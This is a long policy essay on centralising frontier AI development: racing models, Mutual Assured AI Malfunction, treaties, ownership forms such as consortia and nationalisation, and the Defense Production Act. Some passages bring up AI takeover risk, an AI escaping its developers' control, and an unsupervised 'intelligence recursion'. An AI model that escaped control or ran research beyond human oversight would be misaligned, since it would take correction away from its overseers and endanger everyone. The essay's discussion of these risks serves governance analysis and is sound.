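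A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by taking more risks.

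Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. Its expected loss is *ε*/*n*, the extra chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

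*s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*)

This holds as long as *µ* is smaller than *en*. If *µ* is larger, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

For a numerical example, take four American teams and one Chinese team, and compare the risk before and after the Americans merge.

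| Case | Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five fully hostile teams | 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| The four American teams merge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Five teams with milder enmity | 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 50% |
| Five fully hostile teams, skill matters more | 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% |
| The four American teams merge, skill matters more | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% |

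With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the merger cuts the risk from 80 to 50 per cent, but the race with China still leads both remaining teams to take only half the possible precautions.

The improvement shrinks if American companies are less hostile to one another than to China. The risk depends on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*), so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50 per cent risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. Applying an average enmity to all five teams is a rough approximation, since the model assumes they are all equally hostile to one another. Still, merging fairly friendly teams might do little to reduce the risk if it left two bitter enemies.

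But if skill matters twice as much, the merger cuts the risk from 60 per cent to zero. Nobody knows the real value of *µ*, so a government cannot use the model to work out how much safety it would gain from a merger.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the risk of disaster rises when all teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with *µ* and *e* at 1, it rises from 50 to 67 per cent. This matters because two national projects would spy on each other. When capabilities are known, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team that doubled its lead from 0.3 to 0.6 would also double its safety level, which supports Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to improve safety. In the model, merging teams adds no capability, but a real merged team would pool chips and researchers, and might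 be further ahead.

Merging teams increases the risk in one case, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is more likely to win among two teams than among five. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from five teams to two raises the risk from 1.3 to 3 per cent.

### One Western project or several

A real merger would also change China's behaviour, which the model leaves out. Forethought considered this in its 2024 analysis. If pooling compute lengthened America's lead, the United States could slow down later, when AI became dangerous, without losing that lead. Speeding up now might therefore reduce racing overall.

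But several things could cancel out the longer lead. China might centralise too, and more efficiently. A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China could also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Even with a long lead, the US government might find it harder to pause, because it would have justified the project as a way to beat China.

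Centralising would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams within one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain companies even if they stayed separate. Competition also improves safety in some ways. Companies examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and may win customers by being safer. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out these effects, so competition in it can only reduce precautions.

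Forethought concluded that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, but guessed that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It put the chance of an AI takeover below 10 per cent, lower than many people do, and acknowledged that a higher estimate might change its answer. It also thought that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen. This last point is persuasive, since a government able to write good rules for one project could probably also write them for several companies.

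Forethought also rejected the claim that centralisation will happen anyway. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market has room for at least two. Competition law works against a monopoly too. The government could also limit how far ahead one company gets, for example by making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

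### Accepting the premises without the conclusion

An essay that answers Aschenbrenner with the phrase "intelligence on tap" accepts his main premises, that spending on AI will grow about a hundredfold, that AI will be able to do all mental work, and that it will be essential to military competition, but denies that a Manhattan Project follows. Electricity also grew very fast, and every tank and missile depends on it, but no government gathered the electrical industry into a secret programme. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing.

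Governments usually keep only the last few steps of weapons production secret. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but someone who has both still cannot build one without the blueprints and the right engineers. If military AI works the same way, the armed forces can buy a general model and add their own secret data, tools and instructions. Such additions can greatly improve a model's performance. GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent of the problems in a software engineering test by itself, but between 14 and 23 per cent when a product called Devin added tools and a method of working.

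So the premises can all be true without a national project becoming necessary. The alternative is more convincing if the armed forces have to add a lot to the general model, because they can protect what they add. If the model can already plan cyberattacks or design weapons without help, its weights are close to being the weapon, and the comparison with electricity no longer holds.

In their Lawfare article, Chessen and Martell, who see AGI as a general-purpose technology, also warn against relying on one technical approach, because China might succeed with a method that America had neglected. Planners can choose the wrong approach, as Japan's Fifth Generation project showed. But a single authority can fund several approaches at once, as Groves did to produce bomb material. Chessen and Martell also note that private investment is already heavily concentrated on one family of methods, so keeping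 the companies separate would not guarantee variety. Still, an outsider with an unpopular idea can try several investors in a market, whereas a national project would have only one management to convince.

Chessen and Martell also doubt that America should want to compete with China on giant construction projects. China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and each year it was adding five times as much electricity generation as the United States. American export controls on chips favour the United States, though Chessen and Martell expect China to compensate partly by using more of its older chips.

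### Why rivals might sabotage a project

China could also respond by attacking the project instead of trying to outbuild it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that any state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI should expect rivals to sabotage it. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that neither side will attack because both would be destroyed.

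Like Aschenbrenner, they start from the premise that superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance. Every rival would therefore have to treat its development as a threat to their survival. A promise to use it peacefully would not reassure them, since nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the theory, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) identify the most dangerous moment as an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. A small lead could then become an enormous one. The country running the recursion might also lose control of its AI, which would threaten everyone else too.

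Rivals have the means to interfere. Frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and produce so much heat. Hendrycks and Khoja also consider security at most labs remarkably lax. Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity, from cyberattacks on training runs and covert damage to cables or power connections, to the assassination of researchers and missile strikes, to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the continent.

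Katzke and Futerman found only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what was at stake, it might keep the project secret, or its rivals might believe they could still win. A national project with a budget like Apollo's would be almost impossible to hide, and starting one would show rivals how important the government thought the technology was. That leaves the third case, a close race, in which a government has the least time to spend on safety.

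For MAIM to keep the peace, each side must be able to see the other's progress, disrupt it without starting a war, and know roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to discuss red lines, set out increasingly severe responses, and develop ways to verify what data centres are doing. They also want states to avoid protecting data centres in ways rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

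This conflicts with the security argument for a national project. Aschenbrenner wants to keep the weights from China and defend the data centres against attack. Under MAIM, those measures would make China more nervous, since it could no longer watch the project or stop it by mild means. According to Barnett and Scher, security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for other governments to monitor the project and interfere with it. It is doubtful that anyone could reliably maintain that level of security, or that voters would accept it.

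### What critics of the theory say

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable and concluded that AI clearly lacks four of them. AI advances gradually, so a country could approach superintelligence without crossing an obvious line, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Rivals may not be able to see the progress or tell who carried out an attack, and governments do not yet share an understanding of the rules. Wildeford and Delaney were unsure about the other three. A country might lose its ability to retaliate, sabotage might fail because the victim could rebuild or move its training elsewhere, and an AI might escape control, which a nuclear warhead cannot do.

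They also doubt that China would risk a cyberattack, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered that several of these points judge MAIM by the wrong standard, because it relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating after an attack as mutual assured destruction does. A saboteur does not need to survive a first strike, and the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They proposed the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line. They also argued that vaguer threats can work, since no country has tested which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

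Their answer deals well with retaliation and attribution, but it makes visibility more important. A state that plans to act before a rival succeeds has to know how close the rival is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the theory's supporters acknowledge. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, argues that there must also be some level of progress at which outsiders can detect a project and still stop it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would be long enough, but one critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks.

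Researchers at RAND also object that a state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its programme, which is about what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push the state to use safer methods and spend money on defences. This is a weaker claim than that nobody will bid for dominance.

Assuming the United States leads, Delaney's rough personal odds are 70 per cent that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, 60 per cent that China will then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and 60 per cent that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three steps in the theory happening is therefore about 25 per cent. A government considering a national project should focus more on the first two, which imply a 42 per cent chance of attacks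 that delay it by six months or more. These are one analyst's guesses, but even a much lower chance would be a serious drawback, which advocates of a project tend to leave out.

Some analysts at RAND want stability without threats of sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to race or to attack.

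### A ban or treaty

Katzke and Futerman think that two well-informed governments would do better to agree not to build superintelligence. They argue that the governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too. The usual objection, that each would cheat, would hold in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does.

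In one illustration, each state scores 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. The lone racer does badly because it risks a war, the loss of control over its AI and the end of its own democracy. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

This result depends on that score of 2. A government confident that it could win safely might give victory a score of 15, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman also describe how a government could choose to race while recognising the danger. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. A treaty that brought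 the risk from China below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, even if the treaty were far from perfect.

Much therefore depends on inspection. Drawing on research into past arms control, Katzke and Futerman argue that treaties work best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less compute. Post-training is also becoming more important, and inspectors would find it hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial use of the same chips.

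Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, want governments to build an "off switch" first, meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt frontier AI development everywhere. Governments could prepare this before they agreed that a halt was necessary. They compared four scenarios and rated an American national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and the lasting imposition of harmful values or rule. They rated it low-risk only for misuse, because it would keep powerful models out of most people's hands. They rated a halt as low-risk for everything except the lasting imposition of harmful values or rule, which they rated medium. These ratings reflect their belief that losing control is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, and a government that disagreed would rank the options differently. They admit that a halt would be difficult to achieve, would delay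 AI's benefits and might have to last for decades.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a strong way to detect and stop violations, and see deterrence as the route to one. Governments could instead build AGI jointly. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, although the group describes most of that research as work in progress that it does not plan to continue.

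Starting a national project would not rule out a treaty later, and might make one easier to carry out. A government that controlled the country's frontier chips could order training to stop, while a government that had left the chips with companies would first need the legal power to make every company comply. But a government with that control could restart training just as quickly, so its rivals would still want inspectors in the data centres.

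## Choosing between partnership, part-ownership and takeover

A government that decides to centralise AI development must choose how much of the industry to own and how much to direct without owning it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a wide range of options. Measures well short of seizure can give governments a say over who holds a model, who may use it and when it is released.

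The table below lists seven forms in rough order of how much control one state gets. The joint project comes last because the leading state shares its control with others. Governments have tried few of these forms with AI, so the speeds are guesses based on how much law, money and agreement each needs.

| Form | Who owns the chips and weights | Who decides what to train and release | Commercial products | Time to start | How to undo it |
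|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Companies | Companies, after talking to officials | Continue | Weeks | Either side walks away |
| Contracts with security conditions | Companies | Companies, except for work under contract | Continue | Months | Let the contract lapse |
| Minority shareholding | Companies, with the state as part-owner | Company boards, perhaps with a state veto | Continue | Months | Sell the shares |
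| Consortium under a public director | Members own the chips and share the joint weights | The director, within agreed terms | Members sell versions of the joint model | About a year | Members leave or the charter expires |
| State monopoly on large training runs | The project gets new chips; companies keep old ones | The state, for the largest runs | Companies sell smaller or licensed models | A year or more to take full effect | Lift the limits and wait for companies to rebuild |
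| Full nationalisation | The state | The state | The state chooses | Months by decree, years if courts intervene | Sell the companies |
| Joint project of allied states | The partners or their contractors | The leading state, or the partners by vote | Licensed companies in member countries | Several years | Partners withdraw or the treaty expires |

Voluntary agreements, contracts and minority stakes usually leave each company's chips and research separate. These arrangements amount to a national project only if their terms are unusually demanding.

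### Agreements and contracts

Voluntary agreements are quick to make because they don't require a new law. An American executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give officials 30 days' access to new models before release, without requiring a licence. Companies may still find it hard to refuse, since they need the government's help with power, permits and chips. The Cairo Review reported that several AI executives already believed the government expected early access.

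A contract gives officials more influence because they can make payment depend on vetted staff, secure buildings or a separate copy of the model. But the seller can set conditions too. In early 2026 Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon because it would not let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A government that wants the final say over how a model is used needs either a supplier that will accept its terms or a stronger form of control than a contract.

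The Cairo Review expects Washington to rely on a partnership with private ownership, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. A direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability and competition law that officials could not settle quickly, and seizing a leading lab could drive away the researchers it depends on. China has much more power over its companies, but it too has mostly steered them through licensing, state purchasing and access to computing.

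### Buying shares

A shareholder's control depends on the votes attached to its shares. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gives an illustrative example of a leading AI company whose shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If a government held 1 per cent of the shares with 1,000 votes each, and all other shares carried one vote, it would have 91 per cent of the votes. A small stake can also come with a veto. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

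President Trump hinted in June 2026 that he liked the idea of public stakes in AI companies, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Some executives might welcome them. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* warns that a government with a stake would make taxpayers prop up a failing company. The government would also have a financial reason to regulate the company leniently. Selling the shares is legally simple, but a government that has come to rely on the dividends or the veto may not want to.

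Bostrom wants to use shareholding to make a state takeover less likely. Investors all over the world, including rival governments, could buy shares in an AI company, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. The host government could still block unsafe products, halt work on more advanced models and insist on vetting staff, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. Powerful shareholders at home and abroad would then have their own reasons to defend the company's property rights.

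Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer to the rest of the world than an American state project. He compares Gini coefficients, which range from 0 when everyone has an equal share to nearly 1 when one person has everything. Worldwide, share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If all Americans owned a project equally and foreigners owned none of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2 per cent of the world's population. Both figures describe extreme inequality, and the first is an estimate, so the difference is a weak reason to prefer either arrangement.

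A bigger problem is that the government would be most tempted to break its promise not to nationalise when it concluded that the company's model could decide a war. Bostrom suggests writing the promise into laws and treaties and spreading data centres across several countries. The government would then have more to lose by breaking it, but might still do so if it believed its survival was at stake.

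### A consortium

In a consortium, companies pool part of their work but remain separate. The American chip industry formed one, SEMATECH, in the 1980s to catch up with Japan. Its 14 member companies paid half of the $200 million annual budget and the Defense Department paid the rest. The members set the research agenda, and the rules barred SEMATECH from selling chips itself. In 1994 its board voted to stop taking federal money after the 1996 financial year.

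Benson Pham proposes something similar for AI in the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. Companies would hold a majority on the board of a "National AGI Consortium" and match the government's funding. Congress would have to renew the consortium every five years. It would arrange electricity and shared computing, and pay for research that no single company has enough reason to fund, such as better safety tests. It would not develop its own AGI products.

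Members could easily leave Pham's consortium because they would still be training their own models, but for the same reason it would not centralise frontier development. To centralise it, a public director would need authority over the members' chips. The War Production Board, which ran American industrial mobilisation in the Second World War, is a closer precedent. It put business executives in senior posts and relied on companies to run government-funded factories under contract. It closed in November 1945, and companies could go back to making cars because they still knew how. But after two years of joint training, an AI company's own models would be obsolete, so the founding agreement would need to settle in advance who could take the jointly trained weights with them.

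### Ending private frontier training through chips

A state could stop companies from training frontier models by controlling chips rather than buying the companies, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Under the Defense Production Act, the government might make companies accept its contracts, and might control who received scarce materials, services and facilities. If its own project took enough of the computing capacity, nobody else could carry out a frontier run. The companies would keep their owners, staff and existing models, but the result could be similar to nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the feasibility of such measures is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

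Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a slower version that works through the sale of new chips:

1. The project promises to buy the next generation of leading chips, because other customers have already ordered the current one.
2. It builds a computing cluster and trains a frontier model as a pilot.
3. If the pilot and later stages go well, manufacturers sell their newest chips to the project first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else for a set period.
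4. When the project moves on to newer chips, it sells or transfers the old ones to licensed companies and public bodies.

Companies outside the project could still train smaller models or build products on the project's models. Belfield compares the project to a central uranium enrichment plant that supplies fuel to power stations.

Private training could continue at first, because companies would keep the chips they had. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in a month, well above the 10^26 that the largest runs probably passed that year. But if the project carried out a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size that Berg and Ho thought possible by the end of 2027, OpenAI would need nearly ten years to match it with its old chips, even if it stopped serving customers. A government that wanted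 to move faster would have to take over computing time in existing data centres, which would interrupt services that people already use.

The method also depends on chips remaining the main constraint. Belfield concedes that the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or companies learned to train models across scattered sites.

A state could instead ban large private training runs. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a global ban on training models above a set amount of compute, with an exemption for a single international body. A ban would take effect sooner than a monopoly on new chips, but officials would still have to track the hardware to enforce it. Either measure would be easy to repeal, but its effects would be slow to reverse because companies would need to order chips, build clusters and rehire staff before they could compete again.

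### Nationalisation, with or without payment

People who want full nationalisation disagree about what compensation the owners should get. Belfield estimates that paying market prices would cost trillions of dollars. Belfield considers a takeover very unlikely, partly because of this cost and partly because the federal government has for decades had little experience of running large industries.

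A market crash would make the AI labs cheaper to buy. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, see such a failure as the time to nationalise, and argue that public ownership could align the models with democratic values instead of profits. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if the public bails out the industry, it should own it. But Jacobin also puts AI stocks at roughly a third of the stock market, so a crash deep enough to make the labs cheap would leave the government with many other losses to deal with.

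Spencer Ackerman opposes compensating the owners of AI companies that the government takes over. Some readers took the column in Zeteo as a call for a bailout, and one pointed to the large sums France had paid for companies it nationalised in the 1980s. Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that people who held such a dangerous technology had no claim to compensation. He regards the matter as one of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act to take control.

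Ackerman argues mainly that the present owners are unfit. One senior Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and another employee resigned, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Meanwhile, in Ackerman's account, Anthropic was promoting a bill under which regulators would block a model only if it risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building something that could cause extinction or exaggerating to raise their share prices, and Ackerman sees either possibility as a reason to take the technology away from them.

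This is a stronger argument against the owners than for replacing them with the state. Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the American security services, and federal confiscation could bring the two even closer together. The proposed mechanism may also be unsuitable, since putting government orders first is different from taking ownership. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so confiscation would wipe out some of the savings of the researchers the state would need to keep.

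A later government could sell the companies back to private owners, as France began to do in 1986. France could do this because its nationalised banks and manufacturers had continued to operate as businesses. If an AI project had merged several labs and trained one model with their combined staff, there would be no separate companies left to sell.

### The case against any state control

Thierer rejects all these forms of ownership. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and shareholdings or profit-sharing "soft", and thinks both rest on the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competition. He argues that competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and methods to support.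 Companies would then put their effort into pleasing officials, and America would lose the private dynamism that gave it its lead.

Thierer's example of this danger is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American air fares and routes. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter brought in to deal with the board's problems, concluded that it was so protective of the airlines that only abolishing it would help passengers. But the board regulated private airlines without owning them, so the case also counts against some kinds of regulation. Thierer accepts general rules and broad taxes as better ways to handle AI's risks, and would presumably say that a rule for everyone is harder for one industry to capture.

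Pham answers the point about picking winners by arguing that the government can speed up permits, share the risk of building infrastructure and promise to buy the results while leaving companies to compete over the technology. This is a good defence of a consortium like Pham's, but not of a monopoly on training, because officials would then have to choose which methods got the chips.

Thierer's last objection is about free speech. People increasingly use AI to find and produce information, so a government with a stake in a developer could press it to change its models' output. The danger is greatest under a monopoly, because users cannot switch to a competing model, and small when the state buys a separate model for military use. Thierer does not discuss the theft of model weights, so he leaves the main security argument for state involvement unanswered.

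### A project shared with allies

Belfield's preferred form is a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western companies. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the main contractor and allied governments get work and access according to what they contribute. He compares it with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria, with 1 as the best rank:

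| Criterion | Meaning | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People accept it as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders cannot steal the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys a model before rigorous tests | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | It does not set off a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It does not provoke violent conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
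| Not prone to misuse | Its owners do not use it against people's rights or democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It has a reasonable chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five criteria, second on security and last on feasibility. With all seven weighted equally, its ranks add up to 10, against 16 for each of the others. But the ranks are Belfield's own judgements, and the criteria overlap, since racing and conflict both depend on how rivals react. A government that cared most about security would choose the national project from the same table. Belfield presents the comparison as a contribution to a debate and doesn't claim to settle it.

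The practical advantages are easier to accept. Allies could share a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and they have things America needs, such as the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines and the factories of Taiwan's TSMC. The advantages in safety, peace and misuse are less certain because they depend on whether the allies would have any real control. Belfield argues, for instance, that China would be less afraid of a surprise attack because an American president could not easily get the allies to agree to one in secret. But he also expects the US government to make the decisions, inform or consult its partners, and keep the data centres in America under American guard. In that case, a president would not need the allies' agreement to attack.

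Belfield answers that unhappy partners could leave. This threat is credible while the project still needs their machines and chips, but weakens once it has enough of them. Some partners also rely on America for their defence, which makes their threat to leave less credible. An allied project with so little sharing would be close to a national project with foreign contributors, and should rank similarly on misuse and peace.

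Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project designed to share control among nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Decisions about a model's basic aims, its deployment or the release of its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent of the equity between them. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight together would only just reach two-thirds.

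Voting rules are of little use if the country that hosts the data centres can ignore them. Forethought would therefore put half the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that can shut them down. It would also encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and divide them so that two-thirds of the founders must agree to unlock them. But a spy or hostile government would then have nine countries to attack instead of one. Chips also need unlocked weights to run a model, so the hardware would have to stop even the host country from copying them.

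This design would make the allied project's high ranks for peace and misuse more plausible, but Washington would have to give up more control. A government that wanted a national project to gain a decisive advantage would be giving its allies a veto over how to use that advantage. Forethought thinks countries might accept unusual terms if they believed AGI was close, because those left out would fear losing all their power. But the same belief could equally lead America to go ahead alone.

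Time is another difficulty. Belfield's project would grow one generation of chips at a time, with a decision every year or two on whether to continue, and he expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. Forethought uses Intelsat as a model, which countries set up in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. It operated under temporary agreements until permanent ones replaced them in 1973. *AGI and World Government*, also from Forethought, recommends a temporary arrangement for AGI so that the founders do not fix the world's political order permanently. A temporary agreement is also quicker to negotiate, and it gives every member a date on which it can leave or ask for better terms.

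### States with no frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer to take over. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls a jurisdiction without one an "AI middle power" if its market, regional influence or regulation still gives it some say over how companies deploy their models. An AI middle power cannot regulate a model at the point of creation, and it would have to build or attract a frontier developer before it could nationalise one or monopolise frontier training.

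A government with no frontier developer at home can still sign agreements and contracts with foreign companies, and buy their shares if the host country allows it. Bostrom points out that a government with data centres on its territory could seize them as a last resort if the host broke its promises. Joining an allied project would bring more influence, mostly to countries that supply something essential. Under Forethought's plan, even a country outside the project would get cheap access to the models and a small share of the equity if it agreed not to train frontier models. A country with no frontier developer would give up very little by agreeing.

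Several middle powers could also build a project without the United States. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. Belfield imagines combining such a programme with Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers this very much a second-best option, but thinks the possibility of it could help the allies bargain for a place in an American project. Forethought advises them to form a coalition before approaching Washington, because they would have more bargaining power together.

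## Obtaining the legal power to direct or take over AI companies

An American president could make AI companies and their suppliers fill government orders first, but would have much weaker authority to change their models, take their weights or shut down their services. This power comes mainly from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, Farber (2026) wrote that the Act seems to provide for fairly heavy-handed control of the economy.

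The original Act had seven parts, called titles, and Title II let the president requisition property. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, along with powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and credit, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Titles I, III and VII remain, but none of them allows the government to take ownership of a company, so Spencer Ackerman's plan to confiscate AI companies would need another law.

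### What the three remaining titles allow

Title I lets officials attach a rating to a defence contract, and the supplier must fill that contract before any unrated order. The supplier must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order for a data centre would get priority for transformers and cooling equipment too. Companies that delay other customers' orders to comply are immune from claims for damages. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

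Title I also lets the president make companies accept contracts (the priority power) and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions national defence requires. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the priority power well established but the broader powers largely untested. The president can control how a material is distributed across the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing considerable hardship there.

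To expand production that defence needs, Title III lets the government lend, guarantee loans, pay subsidies and promise to buy goods. The government can also install its own equipment in private plants, which might allow it to put government chips in a company's data centre. The sums have been small for a national project. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the Act since the 2020 financial year. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027, less than a third of the $100 billion a year at the bottom of Berg and Ho's range. More than half of its request was for chemicals, strategic materials, missiles and munitions.

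Under Title III of the Defense Production Act, purchases and subsidies totalling more than $50 million for one shortage normally need an act of Congress, though the president can waive this requirement in an emergency. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes a more typical use of Title III, a plan to give refineries up to $150 million.

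Title VII lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used it in a 2023 order, which President Trump later rescinded, to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weight security. The title also allows voluntary agreements, which give companies a defence against competition lawsuits when they cooperate under a government-approved plan. Frontier developers could use one to share chips or divide up research, which would make a consortium easier to set up. Before such an agreement can be made, the president must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Trump made such a finding in a June 2026 memorandum, but it concerned munitions and supply chains (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*).

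### The December 2026 deadline

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, and let it lapse as recently as October and November 2025. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap budget law moved the date to 11 December. The clause that moved it, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for the House vote, changes only the expiry date. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

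Trapnell (2026) reported on 30 November, in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, that Congress had not yet agreed what would follow. Many members expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. That stopgap would need a similar clause to keep the Act's main powers in force. The Act's rules on voluntary agreements and its immunity for companies that obey orders are permanent.

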